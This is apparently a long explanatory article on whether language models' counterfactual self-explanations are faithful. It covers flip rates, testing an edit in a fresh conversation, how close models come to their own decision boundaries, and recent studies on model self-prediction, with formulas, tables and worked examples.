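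But the search doesn't give a reason. It shows that changing "way" to "price" changed "Airline" to "$1,099", and the reader has to work out what that means. This is easy with a short question. But if replacing three words in a long news article changes its summary, the reader may not know whether those words mattered for their meaning, their position or some association from the model's training. The pair of prompts also doesn't show what would happen with a third. The claim that complaints outweigh praise, if true, would apply to many film reviews, while a pair of prompts covers only the two cases tested.

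Some reasons can't appear in an edit because they aren't in the prompt. In the question about peanuts and raisins that Paranjape and colleagues used, a search might find that replacing "sweeter" with "saltier" switches the answer from raisins to peanuts. That explanation would be correct and tested, but it would leave out how the two snacks taste, which a verbal contrast can state. One could show the model both prompts and responses and ask why the responses differ, but its reply would be another self-explanation, and the successful edit would not guarantee that the reason it gave was true.

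## Does the change a model names really change its answer?

A self-generated counterfactual is cheap but comes untested, and the user needs only one more query to test it. The whole procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers a question about an input, for example by labelling the film review "negative".
2. The same model edits the input so that its answer would be the foil, "positive".
3. The user puts the edited input into a new conversation, asks the original question again and compares the two answers.

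In one example, Madsen and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B a CV and asked whether the candidate was a good fit for a senior software engineering job. It answered "no". They then asked it to change at most five words of the CV so that it would answer "yes", and it replaced "Bachelor in Biology" with "BSc in CS". In a new conversation, the model answered "yes" to the edited CV.

### Counting the flips

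Over many inputs, the result of the test is a flip rate:

flip rate = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*f*(*x*′ᵢ) ≠ *f*(*x*ᵢ)]

Here *N* is the number of inputs, *x*ᵢ is one input, *x*′ᵢ is the model's edit of it, and *f* gives the model's answer. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. If a model edits 200 reviews and 150 of the labels change, its flip rate is 0.75. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* uses this formula.

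A stricter version counts an edit only if the new answer is the foil that the user asked for. With two labels the versions agree, but with more possible answers they can come apart. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar give an example in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters solved a problem about a box that holds 2 pounds of jelly beans. Someone adds brownies until the weight triples, then 2 more pounds of jelly beans, then enough gummy worms to double the weight. The model correctly answered 16. The researchers asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, and it changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model answered 26. By the formula above this is a flip, because 26 is not 16. By the stricter version it is a failure. (Starting with 3.5 pounds would have worked.)

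Flip rates also depend on which inputs count towards *N*. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, wrote a usable edit for only 16% of one set of inputs, and 37% of those edits reached the foil, so the user would have got a working counterfactual about 6% of the time. Madsen and colleagues left out refusals and all inputs that the model had initially labelled wrongly. Their prompts asked for the opposite of the correct label. If a model had misread a positive review as negative, the prompt would have asked it to make the review negative, and it could have passed the test by changing nothing.

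### Why the last step needs a new conversation

If the third step takes place in the original conversation, the model can see both its first answer and the request to change it. It may then give the foil only because the user just asked for it, as Madsen and colleagues point out. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) also treats a new conversation as essential.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran the third step both ways to measure how much difference this makes. The table gives the share of edits that reached the foil in some of their most striking cases, from the February 2025 version of the paper.

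| Model | Task | New conversation | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | School maths problems | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 27B | School maths problems | 6% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Guessing whether a person earns over $50,000 | 67% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes-or-no decisions, such as granting a loan | 90% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes-or-no decisions, such as granting a loan | 33% | 9% |
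| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Film reviews | 92% | 54% |

The flip rate jumps in maths because the number the user wants is already in the conversation, so the model can repeat it without solving anything. The falls are harder to explain, though a model may simply repeat its first answer when that answer is in the conversation. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues take both as signs of flawed reasoning, since the earlier messages should be irrelevant to the revised problem. That seems a little harsh, because a chatbot should normally take earlier messages into account. But a flip rate from the original conversation is clearly unreliable, and one can't correct for the bias because it raises the rate in some cases and lowers it in others.

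Only the third step needs this isolation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* compared three ways of asking for the edit, and keeping the first two steps in one conversation gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 settings.

### Film reviews and harder tasks

Madsen and colleagues ran the test in 2024 on five open models, which were two sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Falcon, and Mistral 7B. The models labelled film reviews, answered multiple-choice questions about short passages (two datasets), and judged whether one text follows from another. Film reviews were the only task where the Llama and Mistral models were consistently good at naming changes that changed their answers. The Falcon models did badly on every task.

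They also tested two other kinds of self-explanation. In one, the model lists the words it needs for its answer, and in the other it blanks them out itself. In both cases the model passes if it can no longer answer once those words are gone. Llama 2 70B's word lists passed on the text-comparison task and on the simpler of the two question sets, where its counterfactuals failed, but they failed on film reviews, where its counterfactuals passed. A user therefore can't assume that a model that explains itself well on one task will do so on the next. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same method as its main measure of faithfulness for these three kinds of explanation.

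Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven newer models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on six datasets. Film reviews were again easy. Six of the models reached the foil with 84% to 99% of their edits, and Llama 3.1 8B did so with 42%. On the question about income, the models that reliably produced edits ranged from 6% to 100%. On maths, no model got above 13%. In these tests, the models were simply asked for an edit and were set to pick their most probable words. When they were asked to list the reasons for their answers first and then alter only those parts of the input, Mistral Small 24B rose from 0% to over 70% on maths, but the other models stayed at 10% or below.

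The low maths scores probably have more to do with arithmetic than with self-explanation. To write the edit, a model must work backwards from the desired answer to a suitable starting number. It must then solve the revised problem in a new conversation, where the prompt told it to give only the final number, with no working. An error at either step counts as a failed explanation, and in the jelly bean example the model made errors at both. Knowing how many of the revised problems really had the desired answer would help distinguish faulty edits from mistakes in solving the problems.

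In the paper's table, larger models often succeed more than smaller ones from the same family, although the paper's text describes the opposite tendency. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, for example, beat the 8-billion one on all six datasets. The table's results fit those of *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, which found that flip rates rose strongly with model size.

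### Quoting a phrase or making an edit

A user could also ask the model only to quote the phrase that mattered most, rather than edit the text. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) compared quotes with edits in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*. One of their film reviews acknowledges signs of a very enjoyable film, then ends, "Alas, these are only hints." Llama 3 8B labelled the review negative and quoted that last sentence as the most important phrase. When asked for a version that would flip its assessment, the model changed the sentence to "And indeed, these are more than just hints."

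They used 200 review extracts like this one and the titles of 200 food recalls, which the models had to sort into six kinds of hazard. The flip rates were as follows.

| Model | Food recalls | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma 7B | 41% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 94% |

On food recalls, all three models could find the word that mattered, such as "salmonella", but they often failed to replace it with anything that pointed to another hazard. The Gemma models put asterisks around it. Llama replaced it with "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard. The prompt asked only for a different assessment, without naming a foil, and Randl and colleagues suggest that naming one would help. The models were also poor at classifying the recalls, so they may not have been able to distinguish the hazards reliably.

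To test the quoted phrases, the researchers masked the words of each text in order of their supposed importance and checked whether the label changed. For comparison, they did the same with the words each counterfactual had altered and the words human annotators had marked. On film reviews, the altered words and the words marked by annotators were the best guides to which words affected the label for the two larger models. On food recalls, the quoted phrases were among the best guides, while the words altered in the Gemma counterfactuals were among the worst.

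The human annotators marked what mattered to the task and knew nothing about how these models worked, yet their choices predicted the models' behaviour about as well as the models' own choices did. Randl and colleagues conclude that self-explanations do well on this test by imitating human judgement, and that a quoted phrase is the model's most probable explanation given its training data.

Gemma 2B labelled every fully masked recall "biological", so masking the whole text could never change the label of the 30% of recalls it had already put in that class. Results from counterfactuals are much easier to interpret, because a counterfactual is an ordinary sentence with an ordinary label.

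### Trying again until an edit works

*Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper by the same group, extended the work to three tasks and to models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Counterfactuals still often failed to change the answer, so Randl et al. propose having the model write several candidates, testing each one, and keeping those that change the answer.

This works only if the candidates differ from one another. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. At zero, the model writes essentially the same edit every time, so a second attempt doesn't help. Randl et al. therefore sample at high temperature. They report that the method is on average 16 times faster than SHAP, an established technique that scores each part of an input by running the model on many altered versions of it.

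They also introduce a formula for estimating how many tries a working explanation will take. Elementary probability gives a rough figure. Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of changing the answer, whatever happened on the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At a flip rate of 40%, close to Gemma 7B's on food recalls, three attempts produce at least one success 78% of the time, and six do so 95% of the time (1 − 0.6⁶ = 0.953). The first success takes 2.5 attempts on average. For a flip rate *p*, the number of attempts needed for a chance *c* of at least one success is log(1 − *c*)/log(1 − *p*), rounded up.

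Some inputs are harder than others, which weakens this estimate, as in the CELL comparison. In the extreme case, the model always succeeds on 40% of the inputs and never on the rest, so further attempts do not help. The estimate is therefore likely to be too optimistic for inputs on which the model has already failed two or three times, which are the inputs for which a user would want the estimate.

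If a user keeps only the one edit in six that worked, that edit is as good as any other tested edit, but its success is no longer evidence that the model can predict what would change its answer. The user is then using the model to generate guesses for a search much like CELL's.

### Feedback between attempts

When an edit fails, a user can tell the model what went wrong instead of starting again. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses a loop in which one model writes an edit, a second model labels it, and the first revises the edit if the label is not the intended one. The loop stops at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds. The second model is a classifier, either BERT or RoBERTa, which are older and much smaller language models. The first model is therefore explaining the second model's labels rather than its own, but a user could run the same loop with a single model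 in both roles.

Wang and colleagues compare three kinds of feedback, and not all of them suit someone with black-box access:

- Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen label. Some services return such probabilities and others return only text.
- Feature attribution lists the words that mattered most to the classifier. Two of the four methods, Gradient × Input and AttnLRP, need the model's internals. The other two, SHAP and LIME, need only queries, but a great many of them, and they work best with probabilities.
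- Natural language feedback is a written criticism of the failed edit by the language model that produced it. This needs nothing but text.

iFlip's loop raised flip rates. With OLMo 2 7B as the editor, a single-prompt method changed the label of 58.5% of film reviews, while iFlip changed 96% to 99%, depending on the feedback. On news articles with four possible topics, the rate rose from 30.8% to between 73% and 80%.

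Most of this seems to come from retrying rather than from the feedback. When Wang and colleagues kept the loop but gave no feedback, OLMo still flipped 96.4% of the film reviews and 74.2% of the news articles. They also tried feedback that named random words as important. On the task of editing one sentence to change its logical relation to another, OLMo flipped 67.2% with the random words, compared with 50.8% with no feedback and 66.0% with the best genuine feedback. Perhaps any new hint, even a meaningless one, stops the model from writing the same failed edit again. An ordinary user therefore loses little by just replying "that didn't work, try again".

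It also means that flip rates from a loop can't be compared with those from a single attempt. Wang and colleagues define flip@*k* as the share of inputs with at least one success in *k* rounds. By the calculation above, a model with a flip rate of 40% could have a flip@6 of 95% without being any better at explaining itself. Stopping at the first success also affects the result, because later revisions undid some successful edits when the researchers let the loop continue.

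### Matching records

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) examines this question in entity resolution, the routine business task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. Given records for a Nikon D850 camera and a Nikon D750, a model should answer that they don't match. It might then give the counterfactual that changing "D850" to "D750" would change its answer to a match.

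The researchers tested three language models on ten datasets. Three were synthetic and new, so the models could not have seen them in training. In a single reply, each model had to give its answer, an importance score for each part of the records, and an edited pair that would reverse the answer. The prompts described these explanations but didn't say how to compute them, because the researchers wanted to know what models produce without being given a procedure. Some prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and others included ten worked examples.

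The self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. A model's importance scores also agreed poorly with the counterfactual evidence, so a user could read that the price mattered most and then find that changing another field reversed the answer.

Teofili and colleagues found three methods that alter the records and query the model to be considerably more trustworthy than self-explanations. One of them, CERTA, finds another record that would get the opposite answer and copies its values across, a few at a time, until the answer changes. Minun turns one record into the other by inserting, removing and replacing words. For counterfactuals the comparison is uneven, because Minun stops only when the answer flips, while the self-explanation is a single untested guess. The drawback of the search methods is that each altered pair of records requires another call to the language model.

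Their compromise, Ellmer, uses the model's self-explanation to decide which changes to test first. They report that it finds explanations about as good as those of the search methods, up to ten times more efficiently. For this to work, the self-explanation only has to be right more often than a random choice of where to look. The *iFlip* result with random words is a reason to check whether it is, by running the same search from randomly chosen fields.

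### What a flip proves

If the edited input gets the foil in a new conversation, the edit was enough to change the answer, at least on that run. Whatever the edit left unchanged was therefore not enough by itself to determine the original answer. For example, if the edited film review still names the film but gets the label "positive", the title alone did not determine the original label.

A flip therefore rules out more when more of the original text survives. In one of Madsen and colleagues' examples, a reviewer complains that a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly is awful, feels American and gives its hero an Irish accent. The prompt called for as few edits as possible, but Llama 2 70B rewrote the whole review as praise for a thrilling adventure, and the rewrite passed the test. A model that replaced every negative review with "I loved this film" would have a flip rate of nearly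 100% and explain nothing. Flip rates mean little without a measure of edit size, and *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* reports that flip rates drop when the prompt calls for minimal edits.

A model can also have a high flip rate without self-knowledge. Madsen and colleagues note that a model will pass if it labels texts roughly as people do and edits them roughly as people would. They varied their prompts to ask what "you" would say about the text, what "a human" would say, or what its sentiment was, and the wording made little difference for Llama 2 70B. We would expect the wording to matter if the model used special knowledge of itself. Human-like editing may also explain why film reviews are so easy, since almost any reader knows how to turn a bad review into a good one.

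The test can't check any reasons a model gives for its edit, so Madsen and colleagues told the models not to explain their edits and deleted the explanations that some wrote anyway. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* likewise concludes that counterfactuals are useful evidence about behaviour but give no direct access to a model's reasoning.

In the CV example, Madsen and colleagues read the flip as showing that the biology degree was the reason for the "no". But the edit changed "Bachelor" to "BSc" as well as "Biology" to "CS", and, as with the edited film review, one of these changes alone might have been enough. Two more queries, with "BSc in Biology" and "Bachelor in CS", would probably settle that. If the subject does matter, the model might say that the job requires a grounding in algorithms. But it might equally have learned that the letters "CS" tend to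 appear in the CVs of people who get such jobs, and the flip would look the same. Trying "BSc in Informatics" would be a first step towards distinguishing these two explanations.

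## Do models know the smallest change that would have changed their answer?

An extreme edit can flip a model's answer but explain very little, as with the rewritten Ned Kelly review. In one experiment, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 judged whether houses cost more than $1.5 million, then revised the details of those it had judged cheaper so that its answer would change. In 46% of cases it returned the largest house the task allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. o3 put this house above $1.5 million, but almost any person or model would do the same, so the edit doesn't show how close the original house was to that threshold or which of its features kept it below.

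The experiment comes from *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, which tests how often the changes models give would flip their answers, and whether those changes are the smallest that would. The paper gives the example of a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have to be different for the model to predict low risk. Suppose the model's answer would change at 125. If the model says 110, it passes the flip test, but the clinician may wrongly think that 120 would not be enough. If it says 130, it fails the test, and the clinician may aim for a reduction that doesn't change the model's answer.

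### Mapping every answer

To know whether an edit is larger than necessary, one has to know the smallest edit that works. The researchers made this possible by using tables so small that a model could answer for every row:

- Income: does a person earn more than $50,000? The table covers 80 ages and 24 levels of education, which makes 1,920 people.
- House prices: does a house cost more than $1.5 million? There are 20 sizes, up to five bedrooms, and up to four bathrooms and four floors, which makes 1,600 houses.
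- Heart disease: does a patient have it? The table combines 11 ages, two sexes, eight blood pressures and 11 cholesterol levels, which makes 1,936 patients.

The researchers turned each row into a short prompt in ordinary English. A model's answers to all the rows map its decision boundary, the line where "below" turns into "above". The researchers then asked the model to revise each row so that the model would have given the other answer. They didn't need to run the revised row, because they already had the model's answer to it. The test compares the model's revisions only with its own answers, so it doesn't matter whether the model was right about real incomes or house prices.

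They used two prompts to request the revisions. In the unconstrained prompt, they asked only for a change that would produce the other answer. In the minimal prompt, they asked for the smallest such change, one that would fall "just the other side of your internal decision boundary", and explained how to measure its size.

### Measuring the overshoot

The measure is Gower's distance, which is the average difference between two rows, with each feature scaled by its range:

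*d*(*a*, *b*) = (1/*p*) Σ |*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ| / *R*ₖ

Here *p* is the number of features, *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the values of feature *k* in the two rows, and *R*ₖ is the gap between that feature's highest and lowest values. The distance is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows at opposite extremes of every feature. Education is a rank from 1 (no schooling) to 24 (a doctorate).

The excess distance of an edit that works is how much farther it is from the original row than the nearest row with the other answer is. The edit is an exact match if its excess distance is zero.

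Suppose a model predicts that a 28-year-old with an associate's degree (a two-year college degree) earns less than $50,000, and the nearest row it places above $50,000 is a 28-year-old with a bachelor's degree, one level higher. These predictions are invented, but the ranges, 79 years of age and 23 steps of education, come from the income table. The smallest change that flips the prediction has a distance of ½ (0/79 + 1/23) = 0.022.

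Without constraints, the model might propose a 40-year-old with a bachelor's degree. The distance is ½ (12/79 + 1/23) = 0.098, so the excess is 0.076. The edit works, but it suggests that age mattered, although changing the degree alone would have been enough. With the minimal prompt, the model might propose a 30-year-old with an associate's degree, at a distance of ½ (2/79 + 0/23) = 0.013. This edit must fail because its distance is smaller than that of the nearest row that works.

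Which change is "smallest" depends on a convention for comparing changes. In the heart disease table, changing a patient's sex counts as much as changing his age from 30 to 80. The minimal prompt at least stated which convention applied.

### Too far or not far enough

The table gives each model's flip rate with the unconstrained prompt, then with the minimal one.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
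|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% → 50% | 100% → 15% | 100% → 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 15% | 100% → 10% | 100% → 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89% → 11% | 92% → 13% | 94% → 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93% → 10% | 78% → 21% | 91% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% → 67% | 100% → 18% | 100% → 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% → 52% | 100% → 19% | 100% → 19% |
| o3 | 100% → 50% | 100% → 40% | 100% → 32% |
| Average | 97% → 36% | 96% → 20% | 98% → 27% |

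The unconstrained edits nearly always changed the model's answer, but they were much larger than necessary. The average excess distance for o3 was 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease, where 0.50 is half the greatest possible distance between two patients. Across all models and datasets, an average of 2.9% of edits exactly matched the smallest change that would have worked. Almost all these matches came from the income dataset, and every model scored below 0.5% on the other two.

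The minimal prompt raised exact matches to an average of 14.9%, and no model got above 32% on any dataset. Most edits failed to change the answer. Those that did change it were very close to the smallest possible change, with an average excess of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. That average leaves out every failed edit, so by itself it doesn't show that o3 can identify the smallest change that works. A model that always made the tiniest available change would also score well, because its edits would work only when the original row was already next to the boundary.

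The failures with the minimal prompt are more damaging than the unconstrained results, because only the minimal prompt asked for a small change. A model that returned a mansion under the unconstrained prompt had done what it was told. Still, someone who asks what would have had to be different usually means a nearby alternative, and David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals treats the closest possible world as the relevant one.

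More capable models were not consistently better. On house prices, o3 had almost twice the flip rate of any other model. But on income, Gemma 2 27B, the smallest of the seven, found the exact minimum more often than o3 (31.5% against 26.2%).

### Other prompts and other distances

The researchers checked whether the trade-off depended on their choice of distance by retesting Llama 3.3 70B on house prices with three other measures. Two weight the features differently, and the third compares the meanings of the two descriptions. With each of them, the flip rate fell from 100% to 12% or 13% when the prompt asked for the smallest change. (The row for Gower's distance in the same table repeats Llama's income result, apparently by mistake. The correct figures for house prices show a slightly larger fall, to 10%.)

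They also had o3 write 20 versions of each prompt. Llama's results on house prices barely changed across the versions, and none produced edits that were both effective and small. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference overall for the six models with an adjustable temperature, although Gemma's flip rate on income fell from 50% to 37%.

The checks on distance and wording used one dataset and the model that did worst on it, so they are weaker evidence about the other six models. But those six show the same pattern in the main results on all three datasets.

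### Why the models miss

A model can't locate its boundary if the boundary shifts with the wording of the question. To test whether it does, the researchers asked Llama the income question in 50 wordings. Its answers varied with the wording only in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the edits that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings. This suggests that most of them were not near misses, since an edit inside that band would probably have worked under at least one wording.

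Difficulty calculating distances may explain some of these failures, but it doesn't seem to explain them all. The researchers asked each model 1,000 times which of four alternatives was closest to a given house. Guessing would have scored 25%. The four models that don't reason at length before answering scored between 58% and 72%. The two DeepSeek models scored about 99% and o3 scored 100%, but all three still failed on most minimal edits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored only 71% but had the best flip rate on income.

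That leaves self-prediction, the ability to tell how one would answer a question without answering it. A model needs this to choose the right edit, whether it already knows its decision boundary or tries out candidate edits in its reasoning. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces on house prices and found no explicit attempt at self-prediction. In one case, the model had to edit an 8,000-square-foot house with one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors so that it would value the house below $1.5 million. It reasoned that "more bathrooms usually mean a higher price" and cut the house to 2,000 square feet, two bathrooms and two floors. Its reasoning was about the housing market and didn't include a prediction of its own answer.

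They then gave the model a six-step plan. It had to propose an edit, predict its own answer to it, enlarge or shrink the edit, go through at least five candidates and choose the smallest that it predicted would change its answer. The flip rate rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the average excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. In one trace, the model considered a 10,000-square-foot house with five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors. It calculated that removing 500 square feet was the smallest available change and predicted that this would probably bring the price below $1.5 million. That would be a surprising answer for a house so near the top of every range, and the researchers report that such predictions were often wrong.

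So failure to try self-prediction can't be the whole explanation, at least for this model. The researchers suggest that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation, and they leave open whether better training could fix this. Models may also not know how they produce their counterfactuals. When Teofili and colleagues asked several models what procedure they had followed, the answers differed between models and were largely inconsistent.

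### Self-prediction in newer models

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a rerun on newer ones. Several studies from 2026 do bear on whether newer models can predict their own behavior.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model predicted how often it would behave in a certain way under different conditions, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer in each of many exam subjects if a user objected. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do so. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their behaviour (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead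 of themselves. The largest models were no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves. Predicting rates over many questions is a different skill from finding the smallest change that would alter one answer, but these results give little reason to expect that newer models have acquired self-knowledge simply by being larger.

Training can help with the closely related task of predicting whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on this task. One of their examples is a short program containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". A training question would describe such a renaming and ask whether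 it would change the model's answer. Training substantially improved two Qwen models' answers to these questions, even for kinds of prompts it hadn't covered.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. In a separate comparison of two small models, each learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself. This may not matter to a user, who only needs the prediction to be right. But Karvonen and colleagues had the models judge one proposed edit at a time, which is probably easier than finding the smallest edit that works. When they trained models to write explanations instead, the results were mixed. On new cases, the explanations gave specific counterfactuals that were often wrong, and these misled the stronger of the models that read them.

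The most favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the study of decision boundaries. The researchers asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to answer questions about tables like those above and explain their answers in prose. Other models then predicted how each of the 18 would answer for similar people or patients. They made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they could read the explanations. A model's own explanation helped slightly more than one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

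The two studies are compatible because an explanation that cites a patient's age can help a reader predict many answers without revealing the age at which the answer changes. Similarly, the unconstrained edits nearly always worked because the models could tell which direction to move each feature, but not how far. Mayne and colleagues take the advantage of a model's own explanations over another model's as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the same learned associations, such as between age and heart disease, shape both a model's answers and its explanations, and that another model's associations are slightly different.

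### From tables to free text

The researchers who mapped the boundaries expect models to do worse outside their tables, because two to four features should be the easiest case. They are probably right about finding the true minimum. The film review about the superb cast and the dragging story has only 19 words, but deleting words from it can produce 2¹⁹ = 524,288 versions, about 270 times the number of rows in the largest table. Replacing words produces far more. Nobody can map all of these, so *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* reports that its edits stay close to the original but doesn't claim that they are the smallest possible.

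In another way, text may be easier. With a table, the model has to estimate a threshold, such as the floor area at which its answer changes. A film review has no such number, and replacing "drags" with "grips" is a small, obvious change. Flip rates may therefore drop less sharply for reviews than they did for tables.

The tables also contain every combination of features, including unrealistic ones such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate or a 500-square-foot house with five bedrooms and four floors. The averages weight these the same as realistic cases, and the paper doesn't report results for realistic cases separately. Models might locate their decision boundaries more accurately for the kinds of people and houses that users ask about.

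### Making use of a large edit

How much minimality matters depends on what the user wants to know. When asked to turn a description of a low earner into one of a high earner, Llama 3.3 70B often described someone aged between 30 and 50 with a bachelor's degree. This gives a rough picture of whom the model classifies as a high earner, which may be all a curious user wants. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know what decided their own case, or what to do about it. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), a paper on ordinary classifiers, likewise argues that a change that works but demands a great deal of a person has little practical use.

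The user can also shrink a large edit that works by undoing one change at a time and asking again, as with the edited CV. In the invented income case, the model proposed a 40-year-old with a bachelor's degree. If the user changes the age back to 28, the answer is still "above". If they also restore the associate's degree, it returns to "below". These two queries show that the bachelor's degree was needed and the extra 12 years were not. This method won't always find the smallest change, because a quite different edit might have been smaller.

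An edit that is too small is much less useful, since it shows only that this change was not enough. A user willing to run a few tests should therefore probably ask the model for a change that works and then reduce it, rather than ask for the smallest one.

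## How can you tell whether an explanation is relevant?

Suppose again that the film review could also be labelled "mixed", and that the model explains its "negative" label by replying, "Because the ending makes no sense." This explanation uses evidence from the review and gives a reason to choose "negative" over "positive", but little reason to choose it over "mixed". A user who had expected "mixed" would still not know why the model didn't choose that label.

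A relevant explanation therefore has to use the evidence in the input, that evidence has to favour the fact over this particular foil, and the foil has to be the one the asker had in mind. CoSEM's relevance score, as its abstract describes it, covers only the first requirement, as does most other research.

### Edits that change the evidence

To score the use of evidence, researchers usually identify the evidence in a text from human rationales, the words or phrases that people highlighted as reasons for a label. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* uses such highlights to evaluate counterfactuals that models generate themselves. The researchers tested four Llama 3 models and six Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models labelled film reviews and judged whether one sentence follows from another in pairs from e-SNLI. They then edited each text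 to change their own answer.

The researchers introduce a measure called Evidence-Supported Modification Precision:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

TP is the number of changes inside the highlighted text, and FP is the number outside it. Suppose annotators highlighted "the story drags" and "the ending makes no sense" in the film review. The model changed "but" to "and", changed "drags" to "grips" and removed "no". Two of the three changes fall inside the highlights, so the precision is 2/3, or 0.67.

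This measure scores agreement with the annotators, who knew nothing about the model. If the model treats "but" as a sign of a bad review, changing "but" is informative, yet it is scored as a mistake. The measure also doesn't account for what the new words mean, so changing "drags" to "crawls" would score as well as changing it to "grips".

Larger models did better on both flip rate and precision. The rank correlation with model size, which would be 1 if a larger model always scored higher, was 0.87 for flip rate and 0.78 for precision. Each doubling in size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points in flip rate but only about 3 in precision. Precision averaged 0.26 to 0.34 for the smallest models and 0.50 to 0.59 for the largest, so even the largest models made 40% to 50% of their changes outside the text people had highlighted.

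The paper doesn't report what random edits would score, so it is hard to tell how good these scores are. The smallest Llama model had a precision of 0.33 on film reviews, though its edits changed its own label only 4% of the time, so 0.33 may be close to chance.

Most of the improvement with size here comes below 27 billion parameters, the size of the smallest model in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. This may be why more capable models were not consistently better in that study. With the simplest prompt, the Llama models' flip rate on film reviews rose from 3% at 1 billion parameters to 80% at 8 billion, then only to 82% at 70 billion. The tasks also differ, because reversing a review doesn't require finding an exact threshold. Some of the smallest models may have failed for a reason unrelated to explanation, since a model that labels nearly every review "negative" can hardly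 ever change its own label.

### Listing the important words first

The researchers asked for the edit in three ways. One prompt stated the label and asked for a minimal edit. Another made the same request in the conversation where the model had given the label. The third asked the model to list the words that had caused the label and then change only those words. In the paper's example, the list for the sentence "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" is "dull, predictable, failed, engage". The edited version calls the film engaging and enjoyable and replaces "failed" with "managed".

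Averaging the paper's results over both tasks gives the following figures. Closeness is 1 for an unchanged text and falls as the edit grows.

| Prompt | Flip rate, all models | Flip rate, three largest Qwen models | Precision | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 62% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Same conversation | 65% | 91% | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| List the words first | 63% | 84% | 0.46 | 0.80 |

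The paper's discussion concludes that listing the words first made the edits look more human but less faithful. The averages support a weaker claim, because listing the words produced fewer flips than asking in the same conversation but slightly more than the direct request. Only the three largest Qwen models flipped fewer answers than with the direct request on both tasks. The abstract claims only that the prompt did not consistently improve faithfulness.

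The higher precision is weak evidence of better explanations, because a prompt that only lets the model edit words it has just labeled important will tend to keep its edits inside the highlights. The restriction may also stop a capable model from changing something else that affected its answer.

### Quoted words and human highlights

A user can also ask the model to quote the words that mattered, without editing anything. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, compared such quotations with human highlights. They used four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

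κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of words on which two selections agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most words in a text are irrelevant, and two selections agree on every word that both leave out. Suppose a person marks "drags", "makes", "no" and "sense" in the 19-word film review, while the model marks "but", "drags", "no" and "sense". They agree on 17 words, or 89%. Two random selections of four words would agree on 67% on average, so kappa is 0.68.

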